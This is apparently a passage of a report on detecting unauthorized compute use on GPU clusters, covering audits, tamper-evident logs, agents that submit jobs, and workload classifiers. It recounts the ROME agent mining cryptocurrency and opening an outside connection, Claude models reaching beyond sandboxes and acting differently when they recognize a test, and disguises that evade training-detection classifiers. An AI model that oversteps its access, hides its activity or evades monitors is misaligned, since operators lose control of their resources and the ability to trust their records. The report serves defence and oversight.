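Reconciliation links activity to an account, which doesn't identify a person if several people share it. Where a team needs a shared service account, each person should log in under their own name and then switch to it, so that the login records identify them. If people log in to the shared account directly with SSH, each should at least have a separate key, because the server can log which key it accepted.

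An audit of the central cloud bill can miss some accounts, even if the bill is accurate. An employee might open an account with a company credit card, or a newly acquired subsidiary might keep its own. To find these accounts, finance staff can search card payments and expense claims for cloud providers, and the company can ask its main providers for accounts registered under its email domain. It can also refuse to reimburse cloud costs outside the central account, which gives employees a reason to report old accounts.

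An unapproved rental of eight GPUs is fairly easy to find once the account is on the central bill. It could appear as one eight-GPU machine rented for 720 hours (30 days), which would cost $17,280 at $3 per GPU-hour. The auditor should match each rented machine to a project, because a total of that size could go unnoticed in a large company's cloud spending.

Hardware can be missing from the inventory for ordinary reasons, such as when staff keep spare servers for repairs, borrow machines for tests or delay scrapping old ones. Slurm doesn't provide an independent count, because the totals in its utilization reports come from the number of GPUs an administrator configured, according to the manual on linuxmanpag.es. If nobody added a server to Slurm or the monitoring system, reconciling the two would show no discrepancy.

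Auditors need to check the inventory in both directions. Picking servers from the list and finding them in the building shows that the listed equipment exists, but it can't reveal unlisted servers. To find those, auditors have to pick racks in the building and check that every server in them is on the list. Purchase and delivery records provide another check. If the company paid for 10,016 GPUs and the inventory lists 10,000, with no record of any being returned or scrapped, 16 are unaccounted for.

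Comparing serial numbers is better than comparing totals, because a missing GPU and an unlisted one cancel out in a total. Between physical inspections, the operator can look for unknown devices on its network and for racks that draw more power than their listed servers should.

### Records that administrators can change

SchedMD says that a Slurm user with operator rights can add, change or remove any object in the accounting database, including users and accounts. Slurm normally keeps removed entries and marks them as deleted, but it completely erases any that are less than a day old so that typing errors can be corrected. An auditor therefore can't find every account that ever existed from the database alone, so whoever runs the cluster should separately log each administrative command.

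The most useful protection is to copy every record within seconds, before anyone has a reason to change it, to a separate system run by different people. The cluster's administrators should be able to add records to that system but not edit or delete them. The audit can then compare the two copies. A job that appears in the second copy but not in Slurm's database is a much stronger warning than an unexplained reading.

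Linking the records makes later changes easier to detect. Each record includes a digest of the previous one, so if someone edits an old record, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next record. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the later digests, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to someone outside the team, such as the finance department or an external auditor. If the operator does this every hour, nobody can rewrite records more than an hour old without creating a mismatch with the outside copy. But the links can't show whether a record was true when the system wrote it, or whether an event was left out.

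Records can also be lost without tampering. If Slurm's accounting service is down, the central manager stores new records temporarily, but it starts dropping them when its queue is full. An alert when the service stops would give staff time to fix it. Slurm can delete old records automatically to keep the database manageable, and SchedMD uses a 12-month limit as an example. With that limit and no archive, the accounting records from the start of the alleged intrusions at US universities would have been deleted years before the indictment.

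SchedMD describes an archive server that keeps old records available and recommends preventing it from communicating with the production server. This isolation protects records that Slurm has already moved out of the main database, but an immediate copy is still needed because an administrator could edit a record during the months before Slurm archives it.

The person who investigates unexplained GPU use shouldn't be the one who administers the cluster. A small team may not be able to separate these roles, but someone from another department can pick a few unexplained entries each month and ask to see the maintenance ticket or the replaced part, or to speak to the user who ran the job.

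## What changes when AI agents can start jobs?

Job records identify the account that submitted a job, and until recently a person had nearly always decided to run it. AI agents make that less certain. A researcher can ask an agent to improve a model and find the next morning that it has written new code, submitted a dozen jobs, and submitted more based on the results. Agents often run under the user's own login, so the scheduler lists the researcher as the submitter of every job, including any the researcher would have refused.

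An agent with a user's login can use that person's SSH keys, files and GPU budget, and companies are giving agents more access as the agents become more useful. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, which it would once have refused to do, according to *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). The company splits the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but wider access increases the possible damage.

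Agents also work quickly and at all hours. Suppose one starts eight jobs of eight GPUs each for the 64-GPU project at 6 p.m. on Friday and replaces each job as it ends. By 9 a.m. on Monday it has used 4,032 GPU-hours, almost 19 percent of the project's budget, without exceeding any limit. A person could write a script to do the same, but that person would have decided which jobs it submits.

Unusual activity also becomes a less useful sign of a stolen password. When an account runs unfamiliar programs at 3 a.m., the cause may be an intruder or an agent that the user started the evening before.

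### The ROME incident

The firewall alerts on Alibaba's training servers came from training ROME, an open-source agent that writes code and carries out other computer tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper by the Alibaba-linked team that built ROME, describes the incident.

The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. The training system then scores the attempt and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to limit what the agent's commands can reach.

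Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI agent. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some involved traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected faulty network rules or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

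ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs provisioned for its training. It also opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network, using a method that can bypass a firewall's limits on incoming traffic. Its task prompts didn't include instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require it.

Afterwards, the team combined its logs and sorted the unsafe behavior into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human-set limits, and deceptive or hard-to-audit conduct. It then built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding task that tempts the agent to change protected system files, and produced examples of safe behavior for further training. The account gives no rates of unsafe behavior from before and after this training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. It also mentions no change to the firewall or the sandboxes. The team's sandbox software can restrict each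 sandbox's network access, but the account doesn't explain how the traffic got out.

The team doesn't report how many GPUs the agent used for mining, how long it used them, or whether it earned any coins. Their description would fit anything from one GPU for a few minutes to hundreds for days.

The cause is also uncertain. The team calls the behavior a side effect of reinforcement learning, and Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* similarly suggests that the agent began mining in search of rewards. But the team doesn't show that mining raised the agent's scores. ROME might instead have found instructions in a file it read, or reproduced something from its training data, which included code from about a million public repositories. The team doesn't say whether it checked these possibilities.

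Most scheduling controls would have missed this mining. The GPUs were already reserved for training, so there was no new request for a quota or approval step to refuse, and an audit could have matched the GPUs to approved work. Blocking unapproved outside connections would have helped, as would recording every program that starts on each GPU. Operators can also run an agent's commands on servers without GPUs. The model needs GPUs to generate the commands, but for most programming tasks the commands themselves can run without them.

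### How often agents exceed their access

Before releasing a model, AI companies now test whether it uses resources without permission. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model works in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with credentials or files outside it that the model has no permission to use. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios. The rate for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 3.1 percent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

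A related Anthropic test, Siren, measures how often models reach outside the sandbox and, separately, how often they misuse what is there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks that the model could finish more easily with something outside the sandbox. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Mythos 5 misused outside material in 25.8 percent.

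Every scenario has a hole in the sandbox and something tempting beyond it, and the models in Siren ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so these percentages don't predict how often agents will misbehave on a real cluster. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and 50 of them meet similar conditions. The operator could expect one or two breaches a day at the 3.1 percent rate, and about 20 at the rate for Mythos 5. Both numbers would be zero if the sandboxes had no holes, but an operator rarely knows how many there are. A breach in these tests also means using a file or credential, which falls short of starting a GPU job.

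Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate audit in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test, and this appeared to influence a choice it made. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, so the low sandbox figures deserve some caution.

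Agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic began a review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where internet access was deliberately enabled, Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK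 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

All of these were cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's and the institute's were run with the usual cyber safeguards off, so the results are poor evidence about an agent that is tuning someone's training script. The configuration mistake is more relevant, because it could happen on any cluster. Before putting an agent in a sandbox, the operator should try to reach the internet, the scheduler and other users' files from inside it.

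Operators can also reduce the problem by telling agents the rules. In Siren, models were 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside the sandbox when given a description of it and six explicit rules, including one to stop and report when the task needed something they didn't have. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, also had a large effect, while removing deadlines and warnings about failure had little. These changes take almost no effort, so every operator who allows agents on a cluster should make them. But 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, notes that such measures can't replace a correctly configured sandbox.

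### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

An agent should have its own account, with a named person responsible for it. The operator can then tell from the scheduler's records which jobs the agent started, and can give the agent fewer permissions than its user has. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator can cancel its jobs and close its account while the user carries on working.

This works only if the agent can't access the researcher's credentials. An agent that runs on the researcher's laptop, under the researcher's login, may be able to read the SSH keys stored there and submit jobs in the researcher's name. It therefore needs to run in a separate environment that doesn't contain those keys.

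Giving agents their own accounts creates extra work. Files that the agent writes belong to the agent, so the researcher may be unable to edit them until someone sets up shared permissions. Some agents also delegate work to dozens of others, and creating an account for each would be slow. A reasonable compromise is one agent account per researcher, with a different task number for each piece of work.

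The agent's credentials should expire soon and allow only what the task requires. Slurm can issue short-lived tokens, but a job keeps running after the token used to submit it expires, so the job needs its own time limit. A Slurm token identifies a user but doesn't list permitted actions, so the restrictions have to come from the account or from a separate submission service. That service could hold the real credential and accept only certain requests from the agent, such as jobs of up to eight GPUs that use an approved image.

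The drawback is that long tasks need new tokens when the old ones expire. A service that renews tokens automatically can keep an agent working all weekend, but it needs the same protection as any other system that issues tokens, and someone has to be on call at night to fix it when it fails.

### A compute budget for each task

A project's quota is usually far larger than any single task needs. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test 12 settings of a training program, and each test needs one GPU for five hours, so the task should take 60 GPU-hours. If the task has a budget of 90 GPU-hours, the agent can repeat half the tests, but a mistake can't use up the thousands of GPU-hours left in the project's quota.

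In Slurm, with the "safe" option on, an administrator or a script could create a service class for the task with a total limit of 5,400 GPU-minutes (90 GPU-hours), and allow only the agent's account to use it. The operator should also cap how many jobs the agent can have waiting, because thousands of tiny jobs can burden the scheduler while using hardly any GPU time. If the agent delegates work, the other agents' jobs have to count against the same 90 GPU-hours. Otherwise, ten helpers with 90 GPU-hours each could use another 900.

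Research tasks are hard to estimate, so some useful work will run out of budget. The agent can save its progress and ask for more, but it shouldn't be able to raise the limit itself. If users routinely request ten times what they need so that their jobs don't run out, the budgets no longer provide much protection.

### Human approval at Fred Hutch

Fred Hutch, a cancer research center in Seattle, has published guidance that discourages researchers from letting AI tools directly submit or manage jobs on its computing cluster. It recommends having the tools write workflow files, in languages such as WDL and Nextflow, that describe a multi-step computation. A person then reviews the workflow before it uses shared resources. The center also prefers workflow files because they can be published and rerun, unlike a series of improvised submissions.

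Reviewing a whole workflow takes much less time than approving each job. If an agent submits 200 jobs a day and a person spends two minutes on each, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes. One workflow file could describe all 200 jobs. Reading the file properly may still take an hour, since Fred Hutch expects researchers to understand every line of AI-generated code that they run with sensitive data.

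Fred Hutch's advice on submitting jobs isn't on its list of prohibited uses, and a scheduler can't enforce it when an agent uses a person's login. The center does ban AI tools that send data to outside servers and AI extensions in code editors connected remotely to the cluster. These bans are mainly meant to protect data, but they also keep many commercial agents off the cluster. Models that run entirely on the cluster are generally allowed, and an agent built on one could still submit jobs.

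The main drawback of having a person review each job is that the agent can't act on its results overnight. If it finishes an experiment at 7 p.m. and the reviewer returns at 9 a.m., it loses 14 hours. If it also keeps 16 GPUs reserved, the delay wastes 224 GPU-hours. That may be acceptable for a cluster with sensitive medical data. An AI company could instead approve a workflow with a budget and let the agent change specified settings without another review. Any other change would still need to be reviewed.

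Approval also has to use something the agent doesn't have, such as the reviewer's physical security key. An agent that can read the reviewer's saved login could approve its own jobs.

### Linking each job to an agent and a person

A useful record for a job from the 12-setting task might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Submitted by | Research agent 17 |
| Responsible person | The researcher who started the task |
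| Task | Test 12 settings of the training program |
| Approval | The reviewer's name and the digest of the approved workflow |
| Budget | 90 GPU-hours, 35 already used |
| Model | The name and version of the AI model behind the agent |
| Activity log | A link to the agent's instructions, commands and results |

The submission service should fill in these fields, because an agent could enter anything in a job name or comment. It should also keep the activity log where the agent can't edit it. If one agent starts another, the service should record both so that an auditor can trace the jobs back to a person.

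The person responsible for an agent may not have chosen what it did. Their job is to answer questions and stop the agent if necessary. The operator shouldn't treat every unexpected job as the researcher's misconduct, because that would give researchers a reason to hide their use of agents.

Activity logs made the ROME investigation possible, but searching them can be laborious. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. A wider search then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incident as serious. Few cluster operators could run a search that large. If each log has a job ID, they can start from a suspicious job and read only the logs connected to it. Logs can also contain confidential code and data, so the operator has to decide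 who may read them and when to delete them.

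## Can monitoring tell what a GPU is computing?

A GPU's power draw and memory use depend partly on what it is computing. Training a model, using one to answer requests (inference) and mining cryptocurrency produce different patterns, so an operator can use GPU readings to check whether a job labeled "inference" is really inference. The operator can automate this check with a workload classifier, a statistical model that infers the type of computation from measurements, without access to the program's code or data.

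### How a workload classifier works

A monitoring program records several of the GPU's counters at regular intervals, perhaps once a second, and divides the readings into windows of perhaps 30 seconds. It summarizes each window with numbers called features, such as the average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. A learning algorithm then compares the features of many labeled runs, whose type the developers already know, and finds combinations that distinguish one type from another. The resulting classifier can label windows from new jobs.

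A GPU that alternates between 650 and 450 watts every five seconds averages 550 watts, which could just as well come from a busy inference service. The regular alternation is more informative because customers usually send requests at irregular times.

Some operators already collect suitable data. The Perlmutter supercomputer can provide a series of readings for each GPU in every job, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025).

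These readings have gaps, however. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) reports tests of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and finds that the built-in power reading on the A100 and H100 covers only 25 percent of the running time. Even large changes in power draw during the other 75 percent don't affect the reading. A short burst of computation may therefore leave no trace in the power record, however often the software takes a reading.

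The readings also describe the whole GPU rather than one job. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) tried to record an idle GPU on a shared cluster but measured 99 percent utilization because other users' jobs were running on it, so they had to request exclusive access. Classifiers are therefore easiest to use on clusters that assign whole GPUs to jobs.

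### Why training looks different from inference

In inference, data goes through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running inference on it. Training repeats these steps thousands of times, which tends to produce a repeating pattern in the GPU's readings.

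An inference service that handles three times as much text as a training job does about the same amount of arithmetic. Power readings don't show how much text a GPU has processed, so an operator can't detect training just by looking for three times the power.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested another simple measure, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. On an H100, 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training (35 percent) fell within the range typical of training. Language models came especially close to the ratio typical of training while reading a prompt, before generating an answer. A classifier therefore needs to examine how the readings change over time.

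Rahman and Tajdari consider energy use the hardest thing for a developer to disguise, because training a model requires extra computation. But a developer can spread this computation over a longer period. The energy requirement therefore limits how much training a developer can hide on a GPU in a day, and small amounts may still go unnoticed.

### Early classifiers for mining and other misuse

Several earlier classifiers focused on cryptocurrency mining. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, recorded 28 kinds of processor event ten times a second on two laptops. The laptops mined one of 11 cryptocurrencies or did one of 11 other demanding tasks, such as video calls, games and molecular simulations. Their classifier was nearly perfect, even with five-second samples.

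Gangwal and colleagues measured CPUs, so this result doesn't carry over directly to GPUs. They also assumed that miners want to maximize profit and would avoid disguises that slow mining down. That assumption is reasonable for miners, but someone secretly training a model may accept a slower run because the finished model could still be valuable.

*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) examines mining on a GPU, using readings from NVIDIA's standard command-line tool. It compares mining with a 3D graphics package, a benchmark and a video game, so its results are a poor guide to false alarms on an AI cluster.

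For *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (2020), Zou, Li and colleagues collected 83 legitimate programs, mostly scientific benchmarks, and 17 that a supercomputer's operator would probably forbid, including cryptocurrency miners and password crackers from public code-sharing sites. They ran the programs on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and recorded power, utilization, memory use, and the timing of each operation and data transfer. A recurrent neural network, a type of model suited to sequences, separated the two groups with more than 95 percent accuracy, even though the monitoring tool lost about 30 percent of its utilization samples on average.

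The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that labeled everything as legitimate would be right 83 percent of the time if every program counted equally. Zou and colleagues also defined "authorized" by a list of programs, but a security research project may have permission to crack passwords, and a chemist may lack permission to run a chemistry program for a private client.

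Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), where some of the researchers work, presents the system as an aid to staff. In the lab's *Safeguarding the Nation's Supercomputers* (2020), PNNL computer scientist Kevin Barker says that once users have approval, "we kind of trust them", and that the system should flag strange jobs for a person to examine.

More recently, Benda and colleagues recorded 20 readings from an L40S GPU ten times a second and could distinguish six activities, including a stand-in for mining. But the stand-in drew only 87 watts and registered 0 percent utilization, while a real miner normally keeps the GPU busy. In their energy study, Lei and colleagues found that an L40S drew about 110 watts with a program loaded and almost nothing running, so the stand-in's readings look more like those of a program waiting for work than those of a miner.

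### Detecting training that someone has tried to hide

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the most thorough public test of classification from NVML readings. They tested whether a classifier could still recognize training after someone had disguised it.

They used nine readings, taken once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. NVML provides all nine on NVIDIA GPUs from the past decade, and reading them caused no measurable slowdown.

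The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that the researchers tried to disguise. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included mining, scientific computing, video processing and idle GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 features for each window and used a random forest that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each trained on a slightly different sample of the data. They propose using two such models in sequence. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. The second model uses only patterns and ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so that it depends less on the particular GPU and is harder to fool by imitating a certain level.

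The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of training windows (its recall) and wrongly labeled 3.06 percent of other windows as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

These figures come from tests on runs that the classifier hadn't seen, but its training data included runs with similar disguises. The results for unfamiliar GPUs and disguises are a better guide to how it would do in practice:

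| Test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| All runs pooled | 98.2% |
| Undisguised jobs on a GPU model absent from the training data | 100% on eight models, at least 99.4% on the ninth |
| Unseen disguises, average | 95.2% |
| The same, including disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% |
| Unseen disguises on several GPUs at once | At least 99.6% |
| Unseen disguises designed with inside knowledge | 43% and 87% for the two families tested |

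How well a classifier transfers to new GPU models depends on how varied its training data is. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 percent on data center GPUs, while those trained on one data center model usually scored above 90 percent on another. An operator with few GPU models would do better to start with a shared dataset than to build a classifier from scratch.

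The disguises belonged to 20 families, which the researchers developed over five rounds. In each round they looked for ways to evade the current classifier, then retrained it with examples of the new disguises. Retraining always worked on disguises that the classifier had seen. In one family, the original classifier detected none of the disguises, and the retrained classifier detected all of them. For the tests on unseen disguises, the researchers left one family out of the training data and measured how well the classifier recognized it.

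The 43 and 87 percent results come from the final round, in which the researchers acting as evaders could study the classifier's internal workings. This gives operators good reason to keep their classifiers secret and retrain them regularly. But secrecy isn't enough, because a classifier that hadn't been trained on one of the simplest families, from the first round, detected it only 59 percent of the time.

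Hiding training usually slows it down. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the slowdown makes hiding uneconomic for the largest models, but they have yet to measure it for the white-box disguises (the ones designed with inside knowledge). The high detection rates for jobs on several GPUs are encouraging because large models need many GPUs. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one server, so they don't cover the network traffic between servers in a large training job.

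The researchers also ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with a power meter at the wall socket. For ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. For several disguised workloads, the difference was 180 to 230 watts because they kept the CPU busy. A power meter on each server could expose some disguises that GPU readings miss.

An operator should expect more errors than these figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test data processing pipelines, inference services with many simultaneous users, or disguises written below the level of PyTorch. They also assumed that nobody could falsify the readings, which is reasonable if the workload is run by an ordinary user but not if it is run by someone who controls the machine. For this reason, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses a separate current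 probe on the GPU's power supply.

### How much detailed monitoring slows a job

More detailed readings could reveal more about a computation, but collecting them can be very slow. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks an AI model's size during inference without access to the model itself. Its software, from sept-usc, uses Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA profiler that records detailed counters for individual GPU operations. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a minute's work would take 13 to 54 minutes.

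This rules out continuous use but not brief checks. Wave's model-size test needs readings from only two generated tokens (words or parts of words), so an operator could profile a small sample of an inference service's work. Training jobs are harder to sample this way because their GPUs run in sync, so one slow GPU delays the rest.

Other tools slow programs much less. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares GPU programs with reference measurements of their normal behavior, and its hardware-assisted version slows them by 4.6 percent. In *Seeing is believing* (2026), Chen, Chien and colleagues measured their monitoring system, Unveil, alongside several profilers on a small training job.

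| Method | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Nine NVML readings once a second | Not measurable |
| Unveil, about 400 readings from the server ten times a second | 1% |
| ShadowScope with hardware assistance | 4.6% |
| PyProf, a profiler for AI programs | 5% |
| Nsight Systems, which traces a program's activity | 9% |
| Nsight Compute, as used in Wave | 1,200–5,300% |

The figures come from different GPUs and programs, so small differences between them mean little. But even a small slowdown wastes a lot of capacity on a large cluster. If monitoring slows every job on 10,000 GPUs by 5 percent, the operator loses almost as much capacity as it would by switching off 500 of them.

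Detailed profiling also takes a lot of storage. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the profilers produced up to 2,482 gigabytes of data a day on one computer, compared with 6 gigabytes for Unveil. Most operators should take basic readings from every GPU and use detailed profiling only for jobs that already look suspicious.

### Looking for anomalies without labeled examples

A classifier can learn only the kinds of computation that its developers thought to include in its training data. Anomaly detection flags activity that differs from what came before, whatever the cause, so it doesn't need labeled examples of misuse.

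Unveil is designed to detect faults that slow a job down without stopping it. It divides its readings into three-second windows and uses three statistical models to compare each window with the job's earlier ones. It flags a window if at least two of the models classify it as unusual. In one test, it detected within 34 seconds that GPUs serving a language model were short of power.

The same method might catch a mining program that starts in the middle of an approved job, because the readings would suddenly change. It would be much less useful against a job that was unauthorized from the start, such as a secret training run that behaves the same way all week. Unveil uses the first five windows as its reference, so, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it may miss a problem that is already there and stays constant.

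Anomaly detectors also tend to be less accurate than classifiers. *eACGM* (2025) groups GPU readings without labels and looks for outliers. Its accuracy was 65 percent when several programs competed for the same GPU. When Chen and colleagues tested Prodigy, another detector, more than half of its scores from healthy runs were above the alarm threshold. Research jobs often change phase, crash and restart, so an operator shouldn't treat unusual readings alone as evidence of misuse.

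### Training is not necessarily unauthorized

Training is a large part of the approved work on most AI clusters, so correctly identifying a job as training doesn't show that it is unauthorized. To determine that, operators need to compare the classifier's result with what the job's owner declared. Slurm's workload labels can serve as that declaration.

| Declared work | Classifier's result | Reasonable response |
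|---|---|---|
| Inference | Training | Investigate |
| Physics simulation | Mining | Investigate |
| Training a language model | Training | No alert, though the model could be a private one |
| Open-ended research | Training | No alert if the job is within the project's limits |

The third row describes the most serious weakness. If an employee trains a private model under a project approved for training, the job matches its declaration exactly. GPU readings are unlikely to show whether such a job is authorized, so staff have to read the job's script or ask the employee.

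An operator can also teach a model what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU, using a current probe instead of NVML. The declared work was inference, both reading prompts and generating answers, with idle periods. The monitoring model learned only from recordings of these activities, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways.

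To reduce false alarms, Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster with 10,000 GPUs would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate with much confidence, but an operator would need a stricter rule or a second check.

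The method depends on a complete description of the approved work. When Kimpson left out the recordings of an idle GPU, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of later idle time. Staff would notice these false alarms, but another mistake was harder to spot. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but not to train the monitoring model, the threshold became so high that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 periods of hidden training.

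An operator can find this fault by running a known training job. In Kimpson's test, the working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the faulty one flagged only 0.17 percent. Staff should repeat the test after each change to the monitor, since a lack of alarms doesn't show that the monitor is working.

This approach, like a list of approved program digests, suits a stable inference service much better than a research cluster. But Kimpson's test used one small model, and a real inference service would need recordings that cover different models and levels of demand.

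### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a cluster that prohibits training receives 10,000 jobs a day, five of which are unauthorized training jobs. Suppose also that Rahman and Tajdari's results for 30-second windows apply to whole jobs, so the classifier flags 98.9 percent of training jobs and 3.06 percent of the others. It would then flag about five training jobs and 306 other jobs a day.

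The classifier would flag about five unauthorized jobs and 306 legitimate ones each day, so only 1.6 percent of its alerts would be correct. If staff spent ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take about 52 staff hours a day.

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4 percent of the windows the classifier labeled as training really were training. The difference arises because most of their runs were training, compared with one job in 2,000 here. An operator should therefore be wary of a supplier that advertises the share of correct alerts without saying how common misuse was in the test.

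Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for computer security in general. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag at most about one entry in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alerts are to be correct. Axelsson expected that staff who received too many false alerts would learn to ignore every alert.

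A second check can help a lot, for example if it confirms 90 percent of the unauthorized jobs that reach it and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the legitimate ones.

| Stage | Unauthorized jobs | Legitimate jobs | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 5 | 9,995 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 4.9 | 306 | 1.6% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 4.5 | 3.1 | 59% |

Staff would now have seven or eight alerts a day, which would take about an hour and a quarter to check. The operator would miss slightly more unauthorized jobs, but staff would have time to investigate the alerts properly.

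This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Another classifier using the same readings might misclassify the same unusual simulation. If it wrongly confirmed 20 percent of the 306 false alerts instead of 1 percent, about 61 would remain, and only 7 percent of the remaining alerts would be correct. The record of which program a job ran, or its network connections, would be a better second check. Brief profiling is also more practical for 311 flagged jobs than for all 10,000.

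Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs a probability, so the operator can also reduce false positives by raising the threshold for an alert. This requires no retraining, but the classifier will miss more training jobs. For half of its alerts to be right without a second check, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, one-sixtieth of the rate in the example.

The window results don't translate directly to whole jobs. An eight-hour job contains 960 separate 30-second windows, and at a 3.06 percent error rate the classifier would wrongly flag about 29 of them on each GPU. If one flagged window were enough for an alert, nearly every long job could trigger one. Requiring several flagged windows in a row removes isolated errors, but it doesn't help when a legitimate program resembles training all day. The operator has to measure the error rate for complete jobs on its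 own cluster.

### What to do with an alert

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) treats security incident response as part of an organization's wider risk management. For a GPU cluster, a sensible first step is to decide in advance who may stop a job and what evidence they need. Otherwise, staff may have to work this out while a suspicious job is running.

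When an alert arrives, software can immediately copy the job's script, process list, GPU readings and network records to separate storage. This doesn't disturb the job, so it is worth doing even if most alerts are false. The copying must happen before anyone stops the job, because the usual cleanup script may kill the remaining processes and reset the GPUs. If staff suspect a serious intrusion, they should take the whole server out of use before that script runs.

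Staff then have to look for an ordinary explanation. The job may have the wrong label, or its owner may have recent approval for different work. If the records don't explain the job, staff should contact the owner by phone or in person, since an intruder with a stolen account may also read the owner's messages. A neutral question such as "What is this job doing?" is better than an accusation, particularly when 41 percent of alerts are wrong even after a second check. If an AI agent submitted the job, staff should ask the person responsible for the agent, because the agent's explanation may be unreliable.

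Staff can suspend a job if its owner doesn't recognize it, or if the evidence is strong and they can't reach the owner. Suspension normally keeps the program in memory, which preserves more evidence than cancellation and lets a legitimate job resume later. But the suspended job still occupies GPU memory, so other users may be unable to use those GPUs.

Staff should revoke access when they have reason to think the account is compromised or its owner has broken the rules. This means changing the password, closing active login sessions, and cancelling tokens and keys. They also need to look for other jobs from the account, including queued jobs. If the only problem was a wrong label, correcting the label is enough.

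Once the case is closed, staff should add the result to the classifier's training data. Confirmed misuse is useful because it is rare, and false alerts show which legitimate programs the classifier mistakes for model training. Staff should also check some unflagged jobs at random. Otherwise, the classifier will learn only from cases that an earlier version found.

### The cost of stopping the wrong job

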